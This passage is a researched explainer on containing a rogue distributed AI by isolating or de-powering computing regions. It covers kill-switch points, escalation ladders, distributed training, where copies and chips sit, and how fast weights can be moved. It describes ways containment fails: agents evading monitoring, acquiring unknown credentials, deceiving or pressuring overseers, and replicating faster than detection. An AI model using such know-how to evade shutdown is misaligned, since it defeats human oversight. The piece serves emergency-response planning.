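# Could cutting regions of computing apart contain a distributed AI system?

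## What would it mean to contain an AI system by disconnecting regions?

Regional disconnection is an emergency measure that some researchers have proposed for AI systems that nobody controls any longer. Operators or governments would separate the computing in one area, such as a cluster of data centres, a cloud company's region or a whole country, from computing everywhere else. They could cut the area's network links (isolation), which would leave the machines inside running but unable to exchange data with the outside, or cut its electricity, including backup supplies (a power cut-off). The idea has attracted interest because large AI systems run in many places at once, so switching off one building leaves the rest of the system working.

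### What such a system consists of

The core of an AI system is a file of numbers called weights. Training, the long computation that produces a model, sets these numbers, which hold what the model has learned (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). Running the finished model is called inference. A computer loads the weights onto suitable chips, takes in a question or task, and calculates a response. A copy is one set of the weights, whether stored on a disk or running. Copies of the same file are interchangeable, and destroying one leaves the others intact.

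Running a trained AI system takes far less computing power than training it. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude from this in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, that a finished system could run at many places too small and inconspicuous to have trained it.

One running copy of a commercial service can handle only so many requests, so a popular service needs many copies. Its provider places them in several data centres (buildings full of servers, with their own cooling and backup power) so that a failure in one does not take the whole service down. Cloud companies, which rent out computing, group neighbouring data centres into regions. Vox noted in January 2026 that Claude and ChatGPT already ran across multiple data centres. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), a company can turn off individual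 servers, but no single switch turns off the whole system.

Many AI systems now work as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools as well as answering questions. An agent consists of a model, which produces text such as a request to send an email, and an ordinary program, which carries out the request. The two often run in different places, and *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that different firms usually operate their servers. The paper names six points at which somebody could halt an agent: the model, the program's connections to its tools, the program's server, the model's servers, the chips and the power supply. Intervening at only one of these points does not halt everything. If a cloud company shuts down the program's server, the model keeps running for other customers and someone can restart the program elsewhere. If the developer stops the model, the program may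 still finish the instructions it already has.

### Four different things to stop

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a kill switch as a way to rapidly shut down processes that people believe are contributing to a harmful event. This definition is sensible but doesn't specify which processes to shut down. For a system that runs in many places, there are at least four candidates: the system's operation, its spread to new machines, the coordination among its copies, and its effects on the outside world.

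Suppose a system has copies in Ireland and Virginia, and engineers cut every network link into Ireland. The Irish copies still have electricity, so they keep running. They can no longer spread abroad, although they may still spread to other machines within Ireland, and the Virginian copies can multiply as freely as before. The two groups can no longer coordinate, but each can carry on alone. The Irish copies can no longer send a payment order to a bank in France, though they can still reach a hospital in Ireland.

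If the engineers instead cut the electricity, including the backup supplies, the Irish copies stop running and cannot spread, coordinate or act while the power is off. Copies in Virginia are unaffected. Cutting the power therefore restricts copies inside the boundary more than isolation does, but has no more effect on copies outside it.

Neither measure recalls messages already sent or restores records already changed, and Perez stresses that pending actions may continue on other people's machines after a halt. In one of Perez's hypothetical scenarios, an agent diverts electricity from a country's desalination plants to its own computation. After the agent is halted, the plants still need days to return to capacity.

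The coordination aim is the easiest to overlook. Perez's list of six points omits the channel through which agents communicate. A footnote adds it only because OpenAI agents exchanged messages through a shared software repository in a July 2026 test. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the US research institute RAND Corporation, also begins with three other purposes: hindering a system's actions, slowing its proliferation and eradicating it. It mentions coordination only later, as something an internet shutdown might impede.

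### Containment and removal

Containing an AI system means keeping it from spreading, coordinating or acting further, though copies of it may still exist afterwards. Eradicating it means finding every copy and deleting or disabling it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases a response plan on this distinction. Its stages (contain, eradicate, recover) are close to those that computer-security teams follow after a break-in. The plan allows a system to survive containment as long as it cannot operate freely.

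If engineers lift the containment and restore links and power while copies remain, those copies can resume, and the danger returns to nearly what it was before anyone acted. Gruetzemacher accepts that some recovery work can begin while a system is contained but not yet removed, but wants removal finished before the containment measures end. How hard removal is depends on the incident. When several AI systems have fallen into a harmful interaction that none of them was pursuing, switching off whatever links them may be enough. A system that works against its own removal is much harder to remove, since copies may lie dormant on machines that nobody thinks to search.

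An alternative is never to reconnect. Gruetzemacher considers restoring power but leaving networks off indefinitely, or replacing the network and computing equipment, and thinks people would be unlikely to choose either unless the damage had already come close to threatening human survival. In a less extreme emergency, disconnection gives people time for a search, and its value depends on whether the search can succeed.

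### Three cases

Whether a search can succeed depends mostly on how much people know about where the copies are. Three cases cover the range.

In case 1, the system runs only in known data centres belonging to its developer or cloud provider. The developer then has a full set of controls, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists as monitoring use, limiting the rate of requests, revoking access, updating safeguards and discontinuing the model. Anthropic used the last of these in June 2026. Perez recounts that the US government had ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and that Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. The episode is evidence that a developer can close off a model it hosts. But neither model had escaped or was resisting, so it provides little evidence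 about closing off a model that is working against the closure.

In case 2, copies run on rented machines that investigators can trace. Colgan and colleagues give a worked example, which is also hypothetical. A developer licenses a frontier model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a colocation data centre, a building where many customers keep their servers. The agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins extracting payments. The licence gives the developer no operational control over the adapted agent or its hardware, but investigators can trace the machines through their address, operator and billing record.

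In case 3, copies are scattered over machines that nobody has listed. Gruetzemacher's example is a population of self-replicating agents spread across cloud servers, consumer devices and other small computers. Each agent is unsophisticated, but together they are hard to contain because they are numerous and widely dispersed. Publishing a model's weights for anyone to download creates part of this condition without any system escaping. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such releases irreversible, because nobody can recall weights once they are out, and every control on the developer's list no longer applies to a downloaded copy. A downloaded model is not a rogue system, but if one ever had to be withdrawn, there would be no list of who holds it.

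An incident may also move from one case to another, so a plan that is adequate for traceable rented machines could be wrong a few days later. Gruetzemacher describes a short window in which a capable system has begun to operate independently but still depends on computing that defenders can identify, and has not yet established itself elsewhere. In another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

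### Where disconnection stands among the other responses

All of these measures presuppose a loss of control, which some writers define more broadly than others. Gruetzemacher uses the definition from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers AI systems operating outside anyone's control where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Colgan and colleagues use a broader definition from Somani and colleagues, under which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous system adequately and the consequences may be catastrophic. The broader definition suits them because they are interested in a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware, for which regaining control might be slow and contentious but not ruinous.

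They set out six escalating responses for that situation. Cutting grid power comes last because it is the most costly and least precise. Several of the measures depend on credentials, which are the passwords and digital keys that give a program access to accounts and services. Others depend on transit providers, which carry traffic between networks, and on internet exchanges, the sites where networks connect.

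| Rung | Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the firm using the model | The system conceals its activity, or no human is watching carefully enough |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection; revoking credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
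| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised; a court order could help but takes time |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Transit providers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | Many private parties have to act, any missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are ill-suited, untested or both |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the agent uses computing outside US jurisdiction |

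The reasons in the last column rest on different kinds of evidence. For monitoring and credentials, Colgan and colleagues can point to tests in which agents have shown signs of being able to get around monitoring and have acquired credentials unknown to their operators. For model shutdown, the reason comes from the colocation example, where a licence agreement makes shutdown fail without the agent having to outwit anyone. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to maintain the ability to shut down their models.

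Grid disconnection is considered only when every measure above it has failed. Colgan and colleagues see four ways for that to happen: the developer will not act, the developer cannot act, the system has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or people cannot agree quickly enough that control is lost. A capable system could cause all four by deceiving or pressuring the people who would otherwise order the shutdown, so the failures may well occur together, and multiplying four small probabilities would be a mistake.

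Regional disconnection is compelled network or grid disconnection applied to an area instead of a single facility. The larger scale worsens an existing weakness, since even one building may have more network paths than a single order can reach. But investigators need to know only that the copies are somewhere in the region, not which facility they are in. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a September 2026 article in *Scientific American*, Hall quotes Vermeer, who says that a local cut-off is probably trivial technically ("You literally unplug a cable") and that a worldwide one is close to impossible. Vermeer adds that existing security tools could isolate a system as long as defenders know where it is running. Regional disconnection falls between the local and worldwide cases, and would be most useful when defenders know roughly, but not exactly, where the system is.

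Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes: measures confined to a single data centre, wider restrictions such as shutting down particular cloud regions or parts of the network, and the emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure at large. Incidents that call for the second class may not occur. Gruetzemacher doubts that an incident too big for one data centre would involve only two or three, and expects the necessary response to jump from one site to a great many. If that is right, shutting down regions may be more than most incidents need and too little for the rest. But this is a judgement about incidents that have not happened, and it seems least persuasive for an ordinary commercial service, whose copies may occupy dozens of sites that its provider can list. Gruetzemacher also states that the wider restrictions work only if the system depends on infrastructure that the authorities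 can reach. Copies scattered across consumer devices may not depend on such infrastructure.

Colgan and colleagues similarly limit their claims to US authority and to agents that could not quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. They expect pulling the plug to fail if a system can move to new machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

Research on the most extreme responses has focused on global measures, so regional ones have had less study, even though hardly anyone would want to use the global ones. Vermeer's RAND study examined three global measures: electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude nuclear detonations, a shutdown of the global internet (which it found unlikely to be fully effective), and specialised AI tools for hunting a rogue system. Vermeer chose them because they could have worldwide reach and because the United States might carry them out alone and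 at short notice. Vermeer deliberately set aside more local measures, such as network segmentation and cutting power to data centres, but acknowledged that the omitted options were probably critical to any overall strategy.

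## What does an AI system lose when its regions are cut apart?

Cutting the links between regions stops some of an AI system's activities and barely affects others. Training depends most on long-distance links, but a trained system can act without further training. A running copy often needs nothing from other regions, and agents that work together need only enough link capacity to exchange text.

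### Synchronised training

During training, computers run the model on a batch of examples, measure its errors and calculate how to adjust each weight to reduce them. The result, called the gradient, contains one number for every weight. A model with 72 billion weights has a gradient of 72 billion numbers, and a large training run calculates a new gradient hundreds of thousands of times.

If one site has too few chips, a developer can put a copy of the model at several sites and give each site part of each batch. Each site calculates a gradient from its part. The sites then exchange and average their gradients and make the same adjustment to every copy before any site begins the next batch. Every site therefore has to wait for the slowest one, and a failed link pauses the whole run.

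A very large training run of this kind would need links with far more capacity than any on the public internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical run in which 23 data centres beside American gas power plants, connected by 4,800 kilometres of fibre, train a model with 72 trillion weights. Finishing in 100 days leaves about five seconds per batch, and each exchange of gradients between the sites has to take less than a quarter of a second to lengthen the run by no more than 5%. A signal covers the whole route in about 24 milliseconds, so the main difficulty is the volume of data, which requires 6 petabits per second between neighbouring sites, or 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA. Epoch AI still puts the network's cost at about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. With an ordinary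 10-gigabit business connection, the sites could exchange gradients within a second only for a model of up to about 560 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

So this kind of training runs only over links that somebody has built or leased for it, and companies have started building and leasing them. According to Epoch AI, Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several neighbouring buildings, and NVIDIA tested the training of a 340-billion-weight model in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network of sites that supports a single training job, and Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) adds that a dedicated long-distance network joins them. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that WhiteFibre, a smaller firm, sells access to two data centres 83 kilometres apart that are joined by twelve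 strands of leased fibre and behave as one cluster. Companies are spreading out largely because of limits on electricity and cooling. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) identifies these limits as the reason that clusters of more than 100,000 chips are outgrowing single data centres.

Cutting such a link would stop a synchronised run almost at once. The owner could restart it from the last saved version on one side of the cut, but it would run more slowly with fewer chips. The cut would have no effect on a run that fits inside one region. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses as long as they can get enough power for them, because linking several campuses adds points of failure and engineering work.

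### Training with fewer exchanges

Since 2023 researchers have developed methods that need much less communication. The best known is DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication training), which comes from Google DeepMind. Each site trains its own copy for a number of steps, H, without contacting the others. It then subtracts its current weights from the weights it had after the last exchange. With M sites, the average of these differences is

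Δ = (1/M) × the sum over all sites of (weights after the last exchange − weights now)

The method uses Δ as if it were a gradient to update the shared model, which every site then adopts. Exchanging once every H steps divides the total traffic by H. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) notes that DiLoCo's inventors raised H as high as 500 with only a small loss in performance.

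The early version of DiLoCo still had to send the whole update in one burst. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the weights into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues. Epoch AI estimates that this, combined with lower-precision numbers, cuts the bandwidth needed about a hundredfold. The sites still have to stay synchronized, so losing one can halt the rest.

In April 2026, Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues) described a system that can keep training a model when groups of chips drop out. Each group trains at its own pace without waiting for the others. A central program, the syncer, collects fragments of the model from whichever groups respond, even if only one does, then merges them and sends back the result. A group that was missing receives the current weights when it returns. The researchers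 simulated 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, so a chip failed somewhere in the cluster more than once a minute. Eight decoupled groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, against 58% for a conventional system that could drop its failed parts. Models trained the two ways scored about the same on tests.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement of the method, also reports a real run, in which Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions. The run used links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centres can often supply. In a separate simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, while conventional training needed 198.

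Other groups have trained over the public internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such run on which details are available. Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips, trained a model with 72 billion weights. They repeatedly computed for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates that had been compressed to be more than 146 times smaller. At least 70 participants came and went over the run. The finished model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 and had trained in the conventional way on nearly twice as much text.

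*Agora* (2026), from the company Pluralis Research, describes a training run on much less powerful hardware. Over 40 days, 330 contributors, most of them with consumer graphics chips, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights at 63% of the efficiency of a conventional cluster. Each contributor held only some of the model's layers and passed intermediate results to whoever held the next ones. This lets small machines take part, but it also makes the run more vulnerable to a cut. If all the machines holding a particular layer are on one side of the cut, the other side has an incomplete model and can't continue.

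In DiLoCo-style training every site has a complete model, so a cut does less damage. The syncer's side of Google's system would continue with the groups it could still reach. A group on the other side could in principle keep training on its own data, but its version would drift away from the shared one, and the shared weights would overwrite it on reconnection. It might not be able to keep training, though, because Google's Pathways software allocates the chips and moves the data for every group, and the simulations removed chips instead of cutting a site off from that software. Older versions of DiLoCo would cope worse. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) warns that ignoring failed exchanges can make training unstable, because the exchanges bring the copies back into agreement. The paper's variant lets sites exchange updates without all of them agreeing exactly, as long as their disagreement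 stays small, but a cut lasting days would presumably exceed that limit.

In reinforcement learning, a growing part of training, the model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts takes much of the computing, and machines far from the main site can do it using a version of the model that is a few updates old, typically two to five. INTELLECT-2, the largest decentralised example that Epoch AI found, used more than 800 such machines. After a cut, the main site would have fewer attempts to learn from, while the distant machines would keep generating attempts with an increasingly outdated model and have nowhere to send them.

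How much all this matters for containment depends on the size of the model. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing behind the largest conventional ones. It thought bandwidth was unlikely to keep them small and that assembling enough chips would be harder. Spreading training out is also inefficient. Going from one site to eight with DiLoCo wastes about a third of the computing. A regional cut would still interrupt many of the largest runs that span regions, but it is becoming less reliable. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) observes that governments have found large single data centres attractive to regulate because they are few and easy to detect. Governments mostly keep that advantage when a company spreads a run over its own sites, but not when volunteers train a model over the internet.

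### Running a finished model

None of this limits a system that already has its weights. The minimum hardware for one copy depends mainly on memory, because the chips have to hold all the weights while the model runs. At one byte per weight, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, takes up 671 gigabytes. One server with eight B200 chips has roughly 1,400 gigabytes of chip memory, so the model fits with room for its working data. Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta announced in 2025 with about 2 trillion weights, would need two such servers at the same precision, or a small part of one 72-chip rack. Companies don't publish the sizes of the leading commercial models, but a model would have to be several times larger than Behemoth to need more than one rack.

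Much smaller equipment can also be enough. NVIDIA (2026), which makes the DGX Spark desktop computer, describes running what it calls "frontier-class" models on eight of them. The eight machines fit on a shelf and have 128 gigabytes of memory each, or about a terabyte in total. They would serve far fewer users than a rack in a data centre.

Once the weights are in memory, a copy of the model can answer without using any other copy. It produces its answer one small piece at a time, and each piece requires a pass through the whole model. The chips exchange a great deal of data during each pass, but all of it stays inside the server or rack. This is why the Irish copies in the earlier example could keep working after engineers cut the links.

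There are two important exceptions. The first is a single copy whose layers are spread over machines in different places, as the company Prime Intellect did when it generated training data in its SYNTHETIC-2 project. A cut that separates those machines stops the copy. The second is an agent whose program runs in one region and calls a model in another. A cut between the two regions has the same effect on that program as the developer stopping the model.

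In case 1, where all copies are in known data centres, isolating a region would reduce the developer's service without ending it. Users outside the region would have to rely on copies elsewhere, which would be busier. In case 3, where copies run on machines nobody has listed, each complete copy would continue with whatever it could reach locally.

### Coordination among agents

Agents that work together usually communicate in text. One agent might send another a task, a result or a warning. A 500-word message is about 3,000 characters, or 3 kilobytes.

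A training update is far larger, even after compression. In the Covenant run, the software kept 64 of every 4,096 numbers in the update and used 14 bits for each, 2 for the value and 12 for its position. For 72 billion weights, this comes to about 2 gigabytes, the size of roughly 650,000 such messages. Without compression, at 32 bits per number, the update would be 288 gigabytes, or nearly 100 million messages.

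Epoch AI gives 60 megabits per second as a typical upload speed for a home connection. At that speed, the message takes less than a thousandth of a second, the compressed update over four minutes and the uncompressed one almost eleven hours. If an operator slows the connection to a thousandth of that speed, the compressed update takes three days, but the message still arrives in less than half a second.

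Slowing or removing the fastest links could be enough to disrupt training but would have almost no effect on coordination. To stop agents in two regions from coordinating, operators would have to close practically every path between them, including slow ones and indirect ones such as a shared document. An authority that wants to use isolation should therefore decide beforehand whether it is trying to disrupt training or stop coordination.

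How much the agents lose when the messages stop depends on how they divide their work. If one agent assigns tasks to all the others, the agents cut off from it finish their current tasks and get no new ones. If every agent has the whole plan, the agents on each side can keep pursuing it, though the two groups may duplicate or interfere with each other's work.

### Shared data and the CAP theorem

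Engineers call this kind of break a network partition. The machines on both sides work normally, but messages between the sides don't get through. From either side, the other side looks the same as if it had crashed.

Partitions create a well-known problem for databases that keep the same data in several places. Suppose a bank stores a customer's balance of €100 in both Dublin and Virginia, and the link between them fails. A request to withdraw €80 then reaches each site. If both sites pay out, the customer receives €160 and neither record shows the true balance. If a site refuses because it can't check with the other, the records stay correct but the customer can't withdraw the money.

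The CAP theorem, which the computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed in 2000, generalises this choice. It is named after consistency, availability and partition tolerance. A data store is consistent if every read returns the latest change, available if every working machine answers the requests it receives, and partition-tolerant if it keeps operating when messages between machines are lost. While a partition lasts, a store that accepts changes can't be both consistent and available. Network failures do happen, so designers have to choose which of the two to give up.

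Douillard, Rush and colleagues apply the same idea to training by analogy. Conventional training requires consistency, meaning that every chip works from the same weights, and stops when that isn't possible. Decoupled DiLoCo lets the weights differ for a while so that training can continue.

Running copies of a model hardly face the choice, because they read the weights and don't change them. Two copies that were identical before the cut stay identical however long it lasts, and neither has to check with the other before answering. The conflict arises only for data that the copies change, such as a shared task list, notes from earlier work or an account balance. If an agent system keeps these records in one central database, one side may lose access to them. If each side keeps its own records, the two sets will diverge. That would be unacceptable for a bank, but a group of agents may be able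 to tolerate a good deal of it, since doing a task twice is often only wasteful. A partition that would force a bank to stop serving customers might therefore leave a population of AI agents less organised but otherwise intact.

### Services that regions share

A copy that can do all its calculations in one region may still depend on services in another. Cloud customers need an identity service to check who they are, a scheduling service to find a free machine, and the domain name system (DNS) to turn a name into a network address. If a cut separates a region from one of these services, work there can fail even if every machine in the region is working.

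Amazon's cloud business, AWS, demonstrated this by accident in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to a database service in Northern Virginia that many other AWS services rely on. Two automatic programs were updating the database's DNS entry at the same time. One was running late and installed an outdated list of addresses. The other then deleted that list because it was old, which left the entry empty. From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, programs that looked up the database's address could not open new connections to it.

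Engineers restored the entry by 2:25 a.m., but the failure had already spread. Amazon's scheduling system holds a kind of lease on each physical server and renews it every few minutes through a check that needs the database. Without a valid lease, a server could not accept new virtual machines (the simulated computers that customers rent). When the database came back, so many leases had lapsed that renewals timed out before the system could finish them. Engineers had to slow incoming work and restart parts of the scheduler. A backlog of network settings followed, and then faults in the equipment that distributes traffic among servers. New virtual machines didn't start normally until 1:50 p.m., and AWS says the event ended at 2:20 p.m., fourteen and a half hours after it began.

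Virtual machines that were already running kept working normally throughout. If a cut separated an AI system on rented machines, as in case 2, from the provider's scheduling service, its existing copies might also keep running, but it might be unable to start new ones. Some effects might take longer to appear. In Virginia, some data-analysis clusters failed because their credentials expired and nothing could renew them, and AWS didn't restore the last clusters until early on 21 October.

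Other regions had their own machines and databases and mostly kept working. Copies of customers' data tables outside Virginia still answered requests, though changes to and from Virginia arrived late. But some customers couldn't sign in to Amazon's control panel in other regions until 1:25 a.m. Users of Redshift, the data-analysis service, couldn't run queries with one common type of credential in any region, because a defect made the software consult the identity service in Virginia every time. Amazon's customer-support site switched to another region as planned, but then locked out legitimate users because a separate system was giving it invalid account data. The outage also crippled the messaging service Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. Engineers later debated whether to spread their own systems over several regions (InfoQ, 2025).

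The outage is only a partial guide to deliberate isolation. The network links and electricity kept working, and one missing entry did the initial damage, whereas full isolation would remove every outside service at once. Virginia also performs functions for other regions, so cutting off a different region would probably do less harm outside it and more inside. Still, in this outage a large provider with strong reasons to keep its regions independent discovered dependencies between them only when they failed. An untested list of such dependencies may therefore be incomplete.

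Decentralised projects rely on shared services too. Lidin and colleagues explain that participants in the Covenant run exchanged updates through storage at Cloudflare, an internet company, and used a blockchain to coordinate. Participants who lost access to Cloudflare would drop out of the run even if all their other connections still worked.

The same dependence can hinder the people trying to stop a system. During the outage, once a server's lease had lapsed, Amazon's systems couldn't process further changes to its virtual machines, including shutdowns, until the server got a new lease. If a region were fully isolated, engineers outside it couldn't send shutdown commands or monitor it. It would make sense to revoke credentials and order shutdowns before cutting the links, and to have staff inside the region who can act without those links.

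The table assumes that isolation is complete and that the machines still have power.

| Function | What it needs from other regions | Effect of a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronised training across regions | A full exchange of gradients after every batch, over dedicated links | Stops; the owner can restart it on one side with fewer chips |
| DiLoCo-style training across regions | Occasional exchanges of smaller updates | Degrades in decoupled versions, as the separated models drift apart; older versions may stop |
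| Training with a model's layers spread over regions | A constant flow of intermediate results | Stops, unless one side has every layer |
| Reinforcement learning with distant machines | New weights in one direction, attempts at tasks in the other | Degrades |
| Running a complete copy within one region | Nothing, once the weights are loaded | Continues |
| Running one copy spread over several regions | A constant flow of intermediate results | Stops |
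| An agent program that calls a model in another region | A request and an answer for each step | Stops, apart from instructions it already has |
| Coordination between agents in different regions | Short text messages | Stops across the cut; continues within each region |
| Shared records that agents change | Agreement on each change | Degrades: either one side loses access or the records diverge |
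| Starting new copies on rented machines | Identity, scheduling and name services, if these are elsewhere | Stops or degrades, while existing copies continue |

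## Would copies survive outside the isolated region?

Companies that sell access to AI models routinely keep the weights in several regions so that a local failure doesn't stop the service. Copies therefore usually already exist outside any one region, which also protects the model if that region is deliberately isolated.

### How ordinary practice multiplies copies

Suppose a developer trains a model at one site and sells it worldwide. The training software saves the weights periodically so that a crash doesn't waste the whole run. The developer keeps the final version and often some earlier ones, usually in a cloud company's storage service. These services copy each file to several availability zones (at least three for Amazon's standard storage). The zones are groups of data centres in the same region, with separate power supplies and enough distance between them that one flood or fire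 is unlikely to reach two. Because all of these copies are in one region, isolating the region would isolate them too.

A backup in another region would survive the cut. A customer can set a storage service to copy every new file automatically to a second region, often in another country. If someone permanently deletes a stored version in one region, Amazon's service keeps the copy in the other so that a malicious or careless employee can't destroy both at once. A developer may therefore have to delete a model region by region to get rid of it.

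Serving the model creates many more copies. Each server or small group of servers that runs it needs all the weights in memory, and operators often keep them on a local disk too, to avoid downloading them again after a restart. A company that serves the model from ten regions has running copies in all ten.

Other companies may hold the weights too. Anthropic sells its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, and Google offers a version of Gemini that runs on machines in a customer's building with no outside connection. Cutting network links would not stop those machines from running the model.

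Developers can keep some control over stored copies by encrypting the weights, which makes them unreadable without a secret key. Destroying the key disables every stored copy that depends on it, including copies the developer can't reach. But it doesn't stop a server that has already loaded the decrypted weights, and it fails if someone has kept a copy of the key.

Published weights have no such key, and nobody can recall them. The best published models are close behind the leading commercial ones. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two recent open-weight models, did about as well on cybersecurity tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. So an ability that a developer can still withdraw today may be available in published weights before the end of next year.

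### Where the computing is

A stored copy can't do anything until it runs on suitable chips, so the location of those chips limits where a system could stay active. According to a 2026 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States as of May 2025. All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appeared to have less computing power than a single cluster that Amazon runs for Anthropic.

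In late November 2026 Epoch AI was tracking 99 large AI data centres, with 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Including cooling and other overheads, the total was 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Texas had 15 of the sites, Ohio and Virginia seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa four each. The largest was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s (an NVIDIA chip that analysts use as a unit). Such lists go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from early November, listed Colossus 2 second with 946 megawatts, but by the end of the month it was first with 1,246.

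Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. An authority could therefore ask five companies where most of the chips are. The companies might know less about how the chips are used, since they rent many of them out. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing probably doesn't go to the leading AI developers.

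The rest is much harder to see. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the 86 sites it was tracking in September 2026 held an estimated 44% of global AI computing, which leaves more than half at sites it wasn't tracking. Epoch generally includes an American site only if the finished site will have about 100 megawatts for computing. A server with eight B200 chips, which is enough to run a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, draws about 14 kilowatts. A one-megawatt site, a hundredth of the threshold, could therefore power about 70 such servers.

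There seems to be no public count of the sites with at least one suitable server. Epoch AI has a database of more than 500 clusters of AI chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centres of all kinds in the United States, but many of these may have no AI chips. The report's estimate of the world's total AI computing, equivalent to 17.1 million H100s, gives a better idea of the scale. One eight-chip B200 server counts as roughly 20 H100s, so a thousandth of that total could run more than 800 copies.

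Some of this hardware is missing from official records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The middle of that range would be about a third of the country's AI computing.

The concentration of large sites helps an authority stop a big training run or a service with a billion users, but it is a poor guide to where a single copy could keep running. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of Colossus 2's computing power, which is still equivalent to about 5,000 of the eight-chip servers.

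### How long a copy takes to move

Sending a copy takes at least as long as its size in bits divided by the speed of the link. One terabyte, a plausible size for a large model, is 8 trillion bits, so a link that carries 1 billion bits per second needs 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. The table also includes a 27-gigabyte file, the size of Alibaba's small open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B at one byte per weight.

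| Speed of link | 27 gigabytes | 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 60 megabits per second (typical home upload) | 1 hour | 37 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 3.6 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 10 gigabits per second | 22 seconds | 13 minutes |
| 100 gigabits per second | 2 seconds | 80 seconds |

Real transfers take longer, because other traffic shares the link and disks may not keep up. Still, a data centre with a fast connection could send out a large model in less time than officials would need to arrange a meeting. Isolating the region after that would not keep the weights inside it.

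### The chance that at least one copy survives

Investigators may not know whether copies exist elsewhere. Suppose there are 20 regions outside the cut, and each independently has a 5% chance of holding a copy. The chance that none of them holds one is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one does is about 64%. To bring that below 5%, each region's chance would have to be below about 0.26%, or one in 390.

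The regions are probably not independent, though, because a single cause can put copies in many of them at once. One storage setting may send backups to several countries, and one agreement with a cloud company may place the model in all its regions. Suppose there is a 10% chance that something like this has happened, that each region then has a 50% chance of holding a copy, and that there are otherwise no copies abroad. Each region's chance is still 5%, but the chance that at least one holds a copy falls from 64% to about 10%. If any copies do exist, however, there will be about ten, compared with one or two under independence.

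Dependence can also raise the risk. If a developer keeps exactly one backup abroad, and investigators have no idea which of the 20 regions it is in, each region's chance is again 5%, but a copy certainly survives. A 5% chance for each region could therefore mean anything from a small overall risk to certain survival. Investigators would learn more from the developer's storage settings and its contracts with partners than from a better estimate for each region.

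### The server in Ghana

The Danish shipping company Maersk nearly lost every copy of some essential data in June 2017. Malware called NotPetya, which Russian military hackers had released in Ukraine, spread through the company's network and disabled computers around the world. They included its domain controllers, the servers that record who the users are and what each may access. Maersk had about 150 of these, which continually synchronised their data so that any one could replace the others, but nobody had planned for losing them all at once. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that staff found backups of almost all the other servers but none of a domain controller, and they couldn't rebuild the network without one.

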